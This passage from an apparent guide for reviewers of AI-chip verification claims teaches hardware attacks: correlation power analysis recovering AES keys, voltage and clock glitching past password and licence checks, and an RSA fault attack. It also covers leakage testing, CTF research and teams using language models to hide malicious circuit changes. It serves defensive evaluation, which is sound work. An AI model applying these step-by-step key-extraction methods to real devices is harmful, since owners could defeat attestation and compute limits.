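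Tee and Happel's GPU fingerprints use timing for verification instead, and a reviewer should again ask what produces the signal. A chip's fingerprint should stay the same when its temperature, driver software or other workloads change, and it should differ between two chips under identical conditions. If the fingerprint depends partly on software, the chip's owner may be able to copy it.

The difference in attackers is bigger than the difference in hardware. In most of MIT's attack labs, the attacker is a user without special permissions who shares a machine with the victim, whereas an accelerator's owner controls the host computer. MIT's staff had to install a module so that students could see physical addresses, but an owner can look them up. Owners can also choose which other programs run on the machine, repeat an attack for months and open the case.

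The course's lectures do cover this stronger attacker. MIT's *Reading List* has sessions on hardware security modules, physical attacks and TEEs, and in one group exercise students attack real microcontrollers through a timing side channel. But the attack labs use only software, so students can complete them without learning how hard it is to extract a key from a chip on their bench.

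## Power analysis and fault injection with ChipWhisperer

ChipWhisperer is a set of open-source hardware, software and tutorials for attacking a chip at the learner's own desk. Its *Overview* describes two kinds of attack, power analysis and fault injection (also called glitching). In power analysis, the attacker measures a chip's power use and works out its secrets from the measurements. Fault injection can make a chip skip a password check. Both attacks suit someone who owns the chip, as the party being verified usually does.

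### Notebooks, boards and a handbook

The tutorials are notebooks that combine explanations with Python code for the learner to complete and run. NewAE, the small Canadian company behind ChipWhisperer, publishes them for free and sells the boards. SCA101, the introduction to power analysis, has ten labs. Fault101, the introduction to fault injection, has seven, of which four disturb the clock and three disturb the voltage.

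A learner can do SCA101 without buying anything. According to NewAE's *Hacking at Home for $0-$250*, the course also works with recorded traces. A trace is a record of a chip's power use over a short period, such as one encryption. Fault101 needs a board, because the learner has to see how the chip reacts to each disturbance. The cheapest board, the Nano, can disturb the voltage but not the clock, so it covers at most three of the seven labs. NewAE's *Starter Kits* gave these prices in June 2026:

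| Board | Price | What the learner can attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | Free | Recorded traces |
| Nano | $60 | A small microcontroller on the same board |
| Lite | $368–481 | A small microcontroller, in most versions |
| Husky | $643 | A microcontroller and an FPGA, a chip with circuits that users can reconfigure |
| Husky-Plus | $1,115 | The same chips as the Husky |

Many learners use *The Hardware Hacking Handbook* (van Woudenberg and O'Flynn, 2021) for background. O'Flynn started ChipWhisperer during his doctoral research. The book has 512 pages and a list price of $49.99, and O'Reilly's online library lists a reading time of 15 hours 39 minutes. It starts with threat models and basic electronics, then alternates between explaining attacks and carrying them out. Chapter 8, on power analysis, is free to download. In the NewAE forum thread *Slides about chipwhisperer labs*, a commenter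 recommends the book for background but adds that the notebooks should make sense without it.

SCA101 mostly requires Python, but university courses may require more. TU Darmstadt gives every student a Nano in a course announced in *New Lab Course offered by ImpSec* (2026), and expects them to know C and assembly language as well. NewAE doesn't say how long SCA101 takes, but a guess of two hours per lab gives a total of about 20 hours.

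### Recovering a key one byte at a time

An early SCA101 lab attacks a password check. The chip compares the password one character at a time and stops at the first mistake, so its power use shows how many characters were right, as NewAE's *Large Hamming Weight Swings* describes. For a password of eight lower-case letters, being able to check each letter separately reduces the maximum number of guesses from about 209 billion to 208.

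The later labs use the same idea against AES, a standard encryption method whose keys are commonly 128 bits long. In *Power Analysis Attacks*, a set of lecture slides from TU Graz, Nagpal (2024) calculates that trying every such key at a billion per second would take about a trillion times the age of the universe. But the key consists of 16 bytes, each with 256 possible values, so an attacker who can test each byte separately has only 4,096 values to try.

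Power use makes this possible. When a simple chip handles a number, the power it uses depends on how many of the number's bits are 1. Early in an encryption, AES combines each byte of the input with a byte of the key, then looks up the result in a fixed public table called the S-box. Correlation power analysis tests guesses about the key byte like this:

1. Have the chip encrypt many different known inputs, and record a trace each time.
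2. Guess a value for one key byte.
3. For each input, calculate what the S-box would give if the guess were right, and count the 1 bits in the result. This count is the predicted power use.
4. At each moment in the traces, calculate how closely the predictions match the measurements.
5. Repeat for all 256 guesses, and keep the one with the strongest match at any moment.

For example, if the input byte is 161 and the guess is 121, their XOR is 216, and the S-box turns 216 into 97. In binary, 97 is 01100001, which has three 1s, so the prediction for that trace is 3.

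To measure the match, the learner uses the Pearson correlation coefficient:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i - \bar{h})(p_i - \bar{p})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - \bar{h})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i - \bar{p})^2}}$$

Here *h<sub>i</sub>* is the predicted count for trace *i*, *p<sub>i</sub>* is the measured power at the chosen moment, and the bars mean averages. The result lies between −1 and 1. A value near 0 means there is no linear relationship. The attacker ignores the sign, because power use that reliably falls as the count rises is just as informative.

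NewAE's *CPA on Firmware Implementation of AES* recovers all 16 key bytes from 50 traces, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.93. The learner writes the correlation function, attacks one byte, then extends the program to the other 15. The online version prints the solutions next to the exercises, so learners who want the practice will need to cover them up.

The attacker predicts the S-box's output because the S-box scrambles its input, which makes even a nearly correct key guess give very different predictions from the right key. If the attacker predicted the input instead, a guess with one wrong bit would give almost the same predictions as the right key, and a guess with every bit wrong would give exactly the opposite predictions, which match just as well once the attacker ignores the sign.

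This attack does not contradict the mathematical case for AES. *Introduction to Side Channel Attacks on Embedded Systems* (Craig, 2026), a talk by NewAE's director of engineering, describes it as bypassing the encryption rather than breaking it.

### What noise and countermeasures cost the attacker

The chip's other activity and the measuring equipment add noise, which weakens the correlation. According to Nagpal, an attacker needs four times as many traces if the correlation halves, and twice as many if the variance of the noise doubles.

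Mangard, Oswald and Popp's textbook, also called *Power Analysis Attacks*, includes a rule of thumb for the number of traces. Basic statistics leads to one as well. With *n* traces, a wrong guess typically gives a correlation within about 1/√*n* of zero, purely by chance. The right guess varies by about as much around its true correlation, *ρ*. The gap between the two therefore varies by about √(2/*n*). For the right guess to beat a particular wrong one 99.99% of the time, *ρ* must be about 3.72 times as large as that, which gives

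$$n \approx \frac{2 \times 3.72^2}{\rho^2} \approx \frac{28}{\rho^2}$$

This works for small correlations. At a correlation of 0.1 the attacker needs about 2,800 traces, and at 0.01 about 280,000. At ten traces a second, recording them takes about 5 minutes and 8 hours respectively. In practice the attacker needs somewhat more, because the right guess has to have a higher correlation than 255 wrong ones at every moment in the trace.

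Most countermeasures work by lowering the correlation. One is shuffling, where the chip looks up the 16 bytes in a different random order each time. The attacker then doesn't know which of 16 moments to measure for a particular byte. Nagpal (2024), in *Countermeasures Against Power Analysis*, explains that the correlation falls in proportion to the number of possible positions, so 16 positions mean 256 times as many traces. But an attacker who can find the 16 moments can add up the power used at all of them. The sum always includes the right byte, along with noise from the other 15, so the correlation falls only by the square root of 16. For a chip with an initial correlation of 0.1, the formula gives:

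| Situation | Correlation | Traces | Time at ten per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.1 | 2,800 | 5 minutes |
| Shuffling, simple attack | 0.00625 | 716,800 | 20 hours |
| Shuffling, attacker adds up the 16 moments | 0.025 | 44,800 | 75 minutes |

A vendor could accurately claim that shuffling makes the attack 256 times harder, although a better attacker would need only 16 times as many traces. A reviewer should ask which attack the vendor used to get the figure.

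Another countermeasure is masking, in which the chip splits each secret number into random parts and calculates with them separately, so measuring one part doesn't reveal the secret. An attacker can still combine measurements of several parts, though this usually takes many more traces. Mangard, Oswald and Popp devote a chapter to such attacks, including one on a version of AES with both masking and shuffling. Engineers can also build circuits that use nearly the same power whatever data they process, but Nagpal notes that these are expensive and that small manufacturing differences keep the power use from being exactly equal.

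Limiting how often the chip uses a key can protect the key better, because the attacker may never collect enough traces. Nagpal gives the example of a chip that changes its key after every two encryptions. In the location check, the chip signs any challenge it receives, so an owner could send it millions of challenges of their own and record a trace of every signature. The chip could limit how many challenges it signs each month, but this would only work if the owner can't reset the counter.

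Even that limit doesn't help if an attacker needs only one trace. Some simple versions of RSA do an extra multiplication for every 1 in the secret key, and an attacker may be able to read the key from the pattern in a single trace. Attestation uses signatures rather than plain AES, so a good next step is ChipWhisperer's advanced courses on elliptic-curve cryptography, which many modern signature schemes use.

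### Testing a chip for leaks

*A testing methodology for side channel resistance validation* (2015) proposes testing a chip by looking for any statistical sign of a leak rather than trying to extract its key, because a failed extraction might only mean that the testers weren't skilled enough. The testers sort power traces into two groups between which some secret number inside the chip differs greatly, then check whether the power use differs too. A common version compares traces for one fixed input with traces for random inputs.

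For each moment in the traces, the testers calculate Welch's *t*:

$$t = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1^2}{n_1} + \dfrac{s_2^2}{n_2}}}$$

Here *m* is a group's average power, *s*<sup>2</sup> its variance, and *n* its number of traces. The top of the fraction is the difference between the two groups' averages, and the bottom is roughly how large a difference chance alone would produce. Testers usually report a leak if *t* goes above 4.5 or below −4.5.

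Pure noise would cross that threshold at a given moment only about once in 150,000 tests. But a trace may contain 10,000 moments, so a chip with no leak would have up to about a 7% chance of failing somewhere. Testers can repeat the measurements and check whether *t* crosses the threshold at the same moment again.

A pass is harder to interpret, because the result depends on the number of traces. If the two groups' means differ by 1% of the noise's standard deviation, *t* is about 2.2 with 100,000 traces in each group, and the chip passes, but *t* rises to about 7.1 with a million in each, and the same chip fails. An owner who can keep measuring for months may therefore find a leak that a laboratory missed in a week.

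The test also compares only averages, and masking can make those equal while an attacker still learns something by combining measurements from two points in time. It can miss a leak if the testers put the probe in the wrong place or compared the wrong secret values, and it doesn't cover fault injection. A failed test doesn't prove that an attacker can get the key, since some leaks are useless. A reviewer who reads "no leakage detected" should ask how many traces the laboratory recorded, what it compared and where it measured.

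Leakage testing is the most relevant part of the subject for reading a vendor's test report, but the free notebooks cover it unevenly. ChipWhisperer planned a course of five labs on it, SCA203, but listed them as not ready, with only some of the material available. A learner can practise the basic calculation with SCA101's tools by recording two groups of traces on a Nano.

### Making a chip skip a check

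A processor's circuits need a steady voltage and enough time between clock ticks to settle on the right values. If the voltage drops for an instant, or a tick comes too early, the processor may read a wrong value or skip an instruction. Suppose a program jumps to a rejection message if the password is wrong, and otherwise continues to the instruction that unlocks the device. If a glitch makes the processor skip the jump, it unlocks the device even when the password is wrong. An owner could bypass the licence check in the offline licensing scheme the same way.

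The attacker has to find the right settings, mainly when to disturb the chip, for how long and how strongly. The disturbance must be strong enough to have an effect but not so strong that it crashes the chip, and within that range it may cause an error the attacker can use. With 1,000 possible moments, 20 durations and 10 strengths, there are 200,000 combinations, and trying each one once at ten attempts a second takes about five and a half hours. In Fault101, learners start with the basics of glitching, then use it to get past a password check and make a chip output the contents of its memory.

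Even with good settings, a glitch usually works only some of the time, so an attack's success is best reported as a rate. The chance of at least one success follows the same formula as a regulator's chance of catching a false log segment. With a success rate of 1 in 1,000, an attacker has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 3,000 attempts. Those attempts take 5 minutes at ten a second, or 50 hours if the machine needs a minute to restart after each one. A low success rate may therefore offer little protection, especially if the attacker needs to succeed only once to copy a key.

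The formula also helps judge a vendor's statement that its engineers tried glitching and failed. If they made 3,000 attempts at one setting without success, the true success rate at that setting is probably below 1 in 1,000 but may not be zero. They may also have missed the settings that work. The vendor's report should give the number of attempts, the range of settings and the number of crashes.

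In chapter 7 of the *Handbook*, Van Woudenberg and O'Flynn attack a commercial product, the Trezor One wallet, which stores the keys to its owner's cryptocurrency. The wallet normally limits how much data it sends in reply to a computer's request. A well-timed fault defeats the limit, so the wallet sends extra memory that can include the owner's secret. The book presents such attacks as projects for a home laboratory, but the Trezor One uses a general-purpose microcontroller rather than a dedicated security chip. Anderson estimated in 2008 that breaking a good smartcard would take a year of work and cost over $1 million. The difficulty of extracting an accelerator's signing key could be anywhere in this range, depending on how the manufacturer protects it.

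### What carries over to an accelerator

The basic method works on much more than small microcontrollers. *Introduction to Differential Power Analysis* (Kocher, 2011) reports that attackers have used power analysis against hundreds of devices, from tiny single-purpose chips to complex ones with noisy measurements and many operations running at once. Learners can move some way toward the more complex targets with NewAE's *CPA on Hardware AES Implementation*, in which they attack a microcontroller that runs AES in a dedicated circuit rather than in software. According to NewAE, the FPGA that comes with the Husky can also run an AES circuit.

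A data-centre accelerator is a much harder target than any of these. It runs thousands of operations in parallel and uses hundreds of watts, so the tiny change caused by one secret byte may be lost in the noise. If the correlation is 0.1 on a small board and the accelerator's noise has 100 times the variance, the correlation falls to about 0.01, and a 5-minute attack takes about 8 hours. The factor of 100 is only illustrative, and a learner can't find the real one by measuring a Nano.

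The accelerator's size may also matter less than the part that holds the key. If a small security processor signs the reports, the attacker can try to measure only that processor. Craig notes that attackers can measure emissions wirelessly as well as through a component in the power supply, and Nagpal warns that highly localised measurements may defeat circuits with carefully balanced power use. A reviewer should therefore ask where the signing happens, whether that part has its own power supply, and how close a probe can get to it.

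The introductory labs also leave out much of the work. The learner knows which encryption method the chip uses, can choose the inputs, and has a board made for measuring the chip. The target also signals when encryption starts. On an unfamiliar product, an attacker may spend months finding the right moment before recording a useful trace. SCA201, the next course, addresses part of this problem with exercises in lining up traces that start at different times. The recorded version of SCA101 leaves out even more, because someone else has already set up the equipment and taken the measurements.

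The labs do use a threat model that fits most verification claims, in which the attacker physically has the chip. Learners can measure, disturb and restart it as often as they like, as an accelerator's owner can. In MIT's attack labs, the attacker is usually a program on a shared machine.

Owners with many chips have a further advantage. Nagpal describes profiled attacks, in which the attacker first studies a similar chip whose key and inputs they know, and records how each secret value appears in the traces. The attacker can then recover a key from another chip with far fewer measurements, sometimes only one. A smuggler with a thousand accelerators might spend a year on the first and an hour on each of the rest, if they can get a sample whose key they know.

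Sharing a key between chips is even worse, because extracting it from one chip compromises all of them. Craig warns consumer product manufacturers not to reuse keys, citing Philips Hue light bulbs as an example. Giving each accelerator its own key stops one extraction from compromising the others, but doesn't prevent a profiled attack.

The evidence that ChipWhisperer teaches well is mostly that many people use it. NewAE's *Education & Training* says that over 200 academic publications use or mention it, and the company sells packs of 20 Nanos for classes. Universities presumably find it useful, but these facts don't show whether learners can assess an unfamiliar chip afterwards.

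Learners can test their understanding with the recorded traces. They can run the AES attack on the first 10 traces, then 20, then 30, and note how many key bytes it recovers correctly each time. NewAE suggests plotting the rank of the correct guess against the number of traces. The learner can then add random noise to the traces, predict how the plot will change, and run the attack again. The exercise takes an evening, requires no equipment, and is good preparation for asking a vendor how many traces its laboratory recorded before ending the attack.

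## Capture-the-flag practice and what it teaches

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise, the organisers plant a flaw in a program or device, and players exploit it to recover a secret string, the flag, which proves they succeeded. Players usually have to work out the attack themselves, whereas each ChipWhisperer notebook names the attack it covers.

Most CTFs use the Jeopardy format, named after the American quiz show, in which players choose from a board of separate puzzles in categories such as cryptography or web security. In the attack-and-defence format, every team runs its own vulnerable services and earns points by protecting them and breaking into other teams' services. In some competitions, outsiders do the attacking. *CTF for education* (Lyu, Dotson and colleagues, 2026) describes an American one in which students keep a small company's network running while volunteers attack it.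 In the design-then-attack format, each team tries to build a secure system, then attacks the other teams' systems.

### Options close to hardware

Microcorruption, a free browser game, is the easiest place to start. The player uses a debugger to find an input that opens a simulated electronic lock. pwn.college, a free teaching site from Arizona State University, covers attacks on ordinary computers in more depth, with lectures and exercises. Neither requires equipment, a team or a fixed schedule. MIT's hardware course also has CTF-style recitations, but outsiders can't attend them.

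Some general competitions include puzzles about hardware attacks. *HTB Cyber Apocalypse 2026* (Feyrer, 2026) explains how to solve one from July. A chip's startup program releases a sealed record only to someone with a signed credential. The player times a fault so that the chip skips the instruction that blocks the release, then opens the record using the measurement that seals it, which the chip prints.

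Teams that want to work on real boards can enter the *Embedded Security Challenge* at CSAW, an annual cybersecurity event. The 2026 challenge involves analysing and securing the firmware of a smart-home gateway, but only finalists receive hardware kits.

### One bad signature

A puzzle from CSAW's 2021 embedded challenge is a good example for anyone interested in attestation. A ChipWhisperer Nano signs messages with RSA, and the player has to find its private key. *CSAW ESC 2021 Final Paper*, by Hua, Ratnani and colleagues, describes how their Georgia Tech student team solved the puzzle.

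RSA's public number *N* is the product of two secret primes, *p* and *q*. Anyone who finds one of them can calculate the private key. The Nano saves time by calculating each signature in two halves, one using *p* and the other using *q*. A program supplied with the puzzle then combines them.

Suppose a voltage glitch corrupts only the half that uses *p*. The faulty signature *S*′ and the correct signature *S* still leave the same remainder when divided by *q*, but different remainders when divided by *p*. Their difference is therefore a multiple of *q* but not of *p*, so the greatest common divisor of that difference and *N* is

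$$\gcd(S - S', N) = q$$

For example, if *p* is 7 and *q* is 11, then *N* is 77. If the correct signature is 30 and the faulty one is 52, both leave a remainder of 8 when divided by 11. The difference is 22, and the largest number that divides both 22 and 77 is 11.

The attack goes like this:

1. Get a correct signature on a message.
2. Ask for a signature on the same message again, and disturb the voltage at a chosen moment.
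3. Calculate the greatest common divisor. If it is 1 or *N*, try another moment.
4. Use the prime to calculate the private key, then check that the key produces the correct signature.

It typically took the team less than four minutes. A chip can protect itself by checking each signature with the public key before releasing it, so a reviewer should ask whether an accelerator that signs with RSA does this.

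Before they found this attack, the students spent several hours trying to read the key from power traces, but the Nano could record only enough data to reveal 6 bits. They also wrongly concluded that the approach could never work, because it would give them only the two short exponents that the chip uses for the two halves, and they knew of no efficient way to get the primes from those. One way is to raise the message to the exponent for *p*. The result has the same remainder as the correct signature when divided by *p*, so the same greatest common divisor calculation gives *p*.

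They could also have solved it without any hardware, because their two primes have about 60 bits each and free software can factor the product within seconds. Real RSA keys are far too long to factor this way. The fault attack does work on them, but the four minutes are a poor guide to how long it would take on another chip.

In another puzzle, the team had to extract an AES key. They recognised the program from a ChipWhisperer tutorial and ran the attack from ChipWhisperer's library. The key they found is used in a worked example in the AES standard, so they could have earned the same points by guessing it. A flag shows that a player got the answer, but an instructor has to ask for an explanation to find out whether the player understood the attack.

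### What the learning studies measured

In *Effectiveness of CTF education*, Meinsma, Barjas and colleagues (2022) tried to measure learning at The Hague University of Applied Sciences. In the report, hosted by the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, they describe adversarial thinking as essential for finding vulnerabilities. They ran a three-day question-and-answer CTF for Dutch schools, then repeated it with computer science students. Each day had a quiz question and a practical challenge in each of six categories, so they could look for improvement over the three days.

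The researchers found no clear evidence that players improved over the three days. Players solved more challenges on the first day than on the third, but the challenges may not have been equally difficult, and three days is a short time to expect improvement. Over 100 people seem to have taken part, but only 17 in one event and 19 in the other let the researchers use their data, and many left questions blank, so the team could not draw statistical conclusions.

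Of the 19 players in the report's table, 12 said they had learned a little or a lot on the first day. These answers did not match the scores. One player who said they had learned nothing had solved every challenge, perhaps because they already knew the material. The researchers asked players what it means to have a security mindset, but did not test whether anyone had one.

*Impact of Capture The Flag (CTF)-style vs. Traditional Exercises* (Cole, 2022) compared the two kinds of exercise in an introductory undergraduate class at Washington University. Students reported significantly higher motivation after the CTF-style exercises, but their scores on related exam questions did not differ significantly. This is the most useful of these studies because it has both a comparison and a test. It suggests that CTF-style exercises make the work more enjoyable without obviously harming learning. It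 doesn't show that they teach more, and a modest difference in either direction could easily go undetected in a single class.

Schafeitel-Tähtinen and Lazarov (2025), in *Teaching and Learning Cybersecurity Using Capture the Flag*, surveyed university students in Finland and Czechia before and after a CTF. Measures of knowledge, skill, confidence and interest all rose. Surveys measure confidence and interest reasonably well, but they are weaker evidence of skill, because students who have just enjoyed an exercise may rate their ability higher. A before-and-after comparison also can't show whether students would have gained as much from spending the same hours on ordinary exercises.

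Later researchers can easily overstate such results. In *Hybrid Capture the Flag platform for cybersecurity education*, Askarov, Mukhanov and colleagues cite the Finnish-Czech surveys as support for "measurable improvements in competence". Their own seven-hour event had 36 players in 12 teams and combined attack with defence. They report strong engagement but leave tests of skill before and after the event to future work.

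Lyu and colleagues compare four formats (attack, defence, question-and-answer, and longer games) and recommend combining them. The recommendation is sensible, but it rests mainly on literature and websites, and they acknowledge providing little quantitative evidence on teaching. Some of their figures also need checking, since their percentages for the types of exercise on one popular site add up to 110%.

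There is fairly good evidence that CTFs motivate students, but much less that they improve skill. None of these studies reports asking players to assess a system that might have no flaw.

### When a search finds nothing

CTF players, like Cryptopals learners, know there is a flaw to find. When a reviewer of a real system finds nothing, the reviewer may have missed a flaw, or there may be none.

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a compute meter has a serious flaw, and would have a 30% chance of finding it. Out of 100 such meters, 50 have a flaw, and the reviewer finds it in 15. The other 85 searches find nothing, but 35 of those meters have a flaw. After an empty search, the chance of a flaw is therefore 35 out of 85, or about 41%. If *p* is the chance of a flaw before the search and *s* is the chance of finding a flaw that exists, then

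$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)}$$

With the same 50% starting estimate, better searches give these results:

| Chance of finding a flaw that exists | Chance of a flaw after an empty search |
|---|---|
| 30% | 41% |
| 60% | 29% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 95% | 5% |

The starting estimate matters too. If only 10% of such meters had a flaw, and a search with a 30% chance of detecting it found nothing, the chance that the meter has a flaw would be about 7%. The statement "our reviewers found no vulnerabilities" is hard to interpret without both the starting estimate and the search's chance of detecting a flaw.

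Hiring more reviewers helps if they search independently. For example, a system might have a 50% chance of containing a flaw. If nine people, each with a 30% chance of finding such a flaw, searched independently and found nothing, that chance would fall to about 4%. But if they had all taken the same course and none of them could recognise 40% of possible flaws, it would never fall below 29%, however many of them searched.

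For a CTF player, *p* is 100%, and the formula still gives 100% after a search that finds nothing. The player should keep looking, so CTFs are good practice in persistence but teach nothing about when to stop. The puzzle's category and point value also give clues about the flaw and its difficulty. A player who mistakenly thinks they have found a flaw learns this quickly, because they don't get the flag, while a reviewer might report the same mistake in a memo.

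### Hunting for flaws in a chip design

Hack@DAC is closer to a real review. Its organisers take a working open-source chip design, add security features and plant flaws based on real vulnerabilities. Kanuparthi and Khattri, who help run the competition at Intel, write in *Raising Awareness of Hardware Security Weaknesses* (2025) that teams have two months to search for the flaws remotely, and that the best go on to a 48-hour final. DAC, the chip design conference that hosts the competition, says teams can come from industry, academia or both.

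Players know that the design has flaws, but they have to search a whole chip for them. They report each flaw's severity and impact and suggest a fix, and judges check whether the flaw is real. This is good practice for the third of the four questions, because teams have to explain what an attacker would gain.

In one capture-the-flag design, the chip's startup software could lock certain settings so that later programs couldn't change them. A restart cleared the locks, which was safe as long as only the startup software ran next. But a planted flaw let ordinary software clear the locks by programming the reset controller. If a compute meter protected its limit with such a lock, the chip's owner could raise the limit without breaking any cryptography.

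Kanuparthi and Khattri have noticed that teams whose members can cover different parts of the chip generally do better than teams of specialists. In the early years, many teams concentrated on the cryptography and the processor core. Even professional tools miss flaws, and Chen, Kande and colleagues (2022), who organised a similar bug hunt with industry partners, describe traditional verification techniques as limited in scalability and completeness.

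### Designing a system and defending it

Players in MITRE's *Embedded Capture the Flag* also have to defend a design of their own. MITRE, a non-profit that operates US government research centres, gives each team a physical microcontroller board and a list of requirements. In 2026 teams built secure storage for a chip factory, which had to let users with different roles reach their own data without leaking chip designs. According to MITRE's *Schedule*, the design phase began on 14 January and teams started handing in their work on 25 February. They could then attack each other's designs until 15 April.

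Attackers receive the source code and can take physical measurements of the board. A team therefore has to decide what to protect and against whom, and its opponents test those decisions. This is the most relevant CTF format for someone who wants to assess verification claims, because the designers don't know whether their own system has a flaw.

Ma, Kaufman and colleagues (2025), in *We just did not have that on the embedded system*, studied what teams got wrong in 2023 and 2024. They examined all 47 designs that passed MITRE's functional tests and reached the attack phase, and they interviewed 22 participants. Although security was the point of the competition, only 17 designs had any defence against physical attacks such as power analysis or fault injection. One participant's team gave up on defending against side channels partly because they thought few people knew how to exploit them.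 That may be a fair guess about student opponents, but it would be a bad assumption about a government.

Some teams wrote defences in their source code that were missing from the compiled program. Programmers often erase a secret key from memory after using it, so that an attacker who reads the memory later won't find it. The compiler, which turns source code into instructions for the chip, may remove this step because erasing data that the program never uses again doesn't affect its results. The compiler removed 5 of one team's 10 erasure steps and 11 of another team's 30.

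As with Spectre, attestation would not reveal the problem. A reviewer should ask whether anyone checked the compiled program as well as the source code.

Other teams relied on protections that work on ordinary computers. Attackers often insert their own code into one part of memory, so two teams marked that part to stop the chip from running code there. On a PC, the operating system enforces the mark, but the microcontroller had no operating system, and the mark was in a part of the file that never reached the chip. Of the 22 people interviewed, 21 thought this method would work. A reviewer could make a similar mistake by assuming that a protection on a server's processor also exists on its accelerator.

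Random numbers caused problems too. In 2023, five of the 20 teams started their random number generator from a value that was written into the code or chosen when they built the firmware. An attacker could reinstall the firmware to reset the generator and predict its output. Eighteen interviewees had done only rudimentary tests of their random numbers. One described printing ten outputs and seeing that they were all different, a test that even a predictable counter would pass.

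Ma and colleagues did not measure what participants learned. They had no scores from before the competition, and their interviewees were volunteers. They did find that motivated students can work on a secure system for weeks and miss basic problems, which is a useful warning for anyone who relies on a developer's assurances. Losing no flags in the attack phase doesn't prove that a team's system is secure either, because its opponents may all have tried the same easy attacks, in which case their searches were not independent.

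The competition is free, but each team needs a teacher or faculty member as a sponsor. MITRE accepts teams of one but warns that those with fewer than three students may struggle. A governance researcher outside a university will probably find it easier to copy the format with a colleague than to enter.

### AI as player and tutor

AI models can now solve many CTF puzzles. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the challenges it ran from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 tasks from past competitions, given 30 attempts at each. The tasks are mostly software and cryptography puzzles. A flag confirms success, so a model can keep trying until it succeeds. This isn't possible when nobody knows whether a flaw exists.

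Teams also use AI to search chip designs. Kanuparthi and Khattri wrote in November 2025 that for two years most Hack@DAC teams had used AI tools for every flaw they submitted. The teams began with public chatbots, and by 2025 most were using models they had trained themselves. Organisers have since built contests around AI. In IEEE HOST's *AI-based Hardware Attacks (AHA!) Challenge* in May 2026, some teams used language models to hide malicious changes in circuits and others used them to look for those changes. In July, SETH Lab's *Autonomous LLM Silicon Red-Teaming & Hardware Exploitation Challenge* tested whether AI could break a chip's security before manufacture.

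A list of solved challenges is therefore weaker evidence of a person's skill than it used to be. MITRE says students have used its competition to build résumés and find internships, but employers now have more reason to ask applicants how they solved the challenges.

Learners also have to decide how much help to accept. In a randomised trial that Anthropic published in January 2026, Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked without one. The AI group finished the tasks slightly sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. The score gap was largest on questions about debugging, which is probably the part of programming most like security review.

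Participants who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better on the quiz than those who let it write the code. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked more questions. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later.

A larger trial gives some support for asking for hints. Bastani and colleagues gave Turkish secondary school students access to AI while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did better during practice than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that both groups took without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss. Neither trial involved security, but a CTF player who asks AI for the solution is practising in much the same way as the students with the ordinary chatbot.

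### Practising alone

Someone learning alone could start with a few Microcorruption levels and, before each attack, write down which of the lock designer's assumptions it will break. If they get stuck, they can ask an AI assistant to explain a concept or suggest where to look, then finish the attack themselves. Repeating the attack a week later without help tests whether they learned it.

A learner who can read chip designs can use past Hack@DAC competitions to estimate their own chance of finding a flaw. The organisers publish each design afterwards with the full list of planted flaws. The learner searches a design for a fixed number of hours without looking at the list, then counts how many of the listed flaws they found. If they find 6 out of 20, their estimate is 30%, although with so few flaws the true rate could plausibly be between 12% and 54%. If they then searched a new design that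 they thought had a 50% chance of containing a flaw, and found nothing, that chance would fall to between 32% and 47%. Natural flaws may also be harder to find than planted ones.

Beginners can practise finding flaws in written designs instead. A colleague writes a one-page scheme for signed compute reports and tosses a coin to decide whether to weaken it, for example by leaving out the fresh challenge. The learner has an hour to estimate the chance that the scheme contains a planted flaw and to propose a test whose result would change that estimate. After 20 or more schemes, they can check whether about 40% of those they rated near 40% contained a planted flaw. An AI model can write the schemes if no colleague is available, but the learner should check its answer key, because the schemes may also contain accidental flaws.

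## Bootcamps with attestation and confidential-computing labs

A bootcamp is a short full-time course in which the organisers choose the topics and staff help with mistakes that someone practising alone would have to notice themselves. Two groups have designed bootcamps for people interested in AI safety, and a solo learner can use their outlines.

The AI Security Forum's *Cybersecurity Bootcamp for AI Security* is free, lasts two to six weeks and requires no security background. The published summary covers ten days, each on one vulnerability and one control (a measure that protects against it). A typical day starts with an hour's lecture, usually about a famous incident in which the victim lacked that control. Participants then spend about seven hours building the control in pairs, with teaching assistants available to help.

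The AI Security Bootcamp, a separate programme, first ran in London in August 2025. *Apply to the AI Security Bootcamp* (2025) advertised 20 places for people who had worked with machine learning but were new to security. It described three weeks of exercises and an optional fourth week for a mentored project. The second run, in Singapore in April 2026, lasted seven days and had 10 to 12 places for experienced security professionals.

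| | AI Security Forum | London | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security experience | None needed | Optional | Five years or more |
| Attestation | One day | Not listed | Not listed by name |
| GPU confidential computing | One day | Not listed by name | Part of one day |
| Side channels | One day | Not listed | Not listed |
| Governance of hardware | Not listed | Not listed | Part of one day |

Much of the London programme covered basic security and attacks against AI models, such as copying a model by querying it. The Singapore programme was more relevant to governance, with sessions on data centres, hardware supply chains and treaty violations, but most governance researchers would not have met its entry requirements. For someone who assesses verification claims, the best outline is therefore days 2 to 4 of the AI Security Forum syllabus, which cover attestation, GPU confidential computing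 and side channels.

The public announcements for London and Singapore list topics but contain no exercises, so a solo learner has to find labs elsewhere. They also give no results, and when the organisers advertised Singapore, they mentioned the London course without saying what its participants had learned or done since. The AI Security Forum describes what attendees should be able to do by the end, which isn't evidence that they can do it.

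According to the page for *AI Safety x Cybersecurity Meetup*, a public event held during the Singapore course, the course's participants included security professionals from Meta, Microsoft and IBM and PhD researchers from Cambridge and Berkeley. Because the course attracted such capable people, it would be hard to attribute their later work to seven days of teaching.

Pairing incidents with controls makes the material memorable, but it can make a control look more effective than it is. The attestation day uses Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges while operators saw normal readings. Attestation might have revealed the worm's drivers on the Windows computers it infected, if someone had kept a strict list of approved drivers. It would not have covered the industrial controllers that ran the centrifuges, which did not support it. A solo learner should check whether each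 control would have stopped the incident it is paired with.

### An attestation lab, step by step

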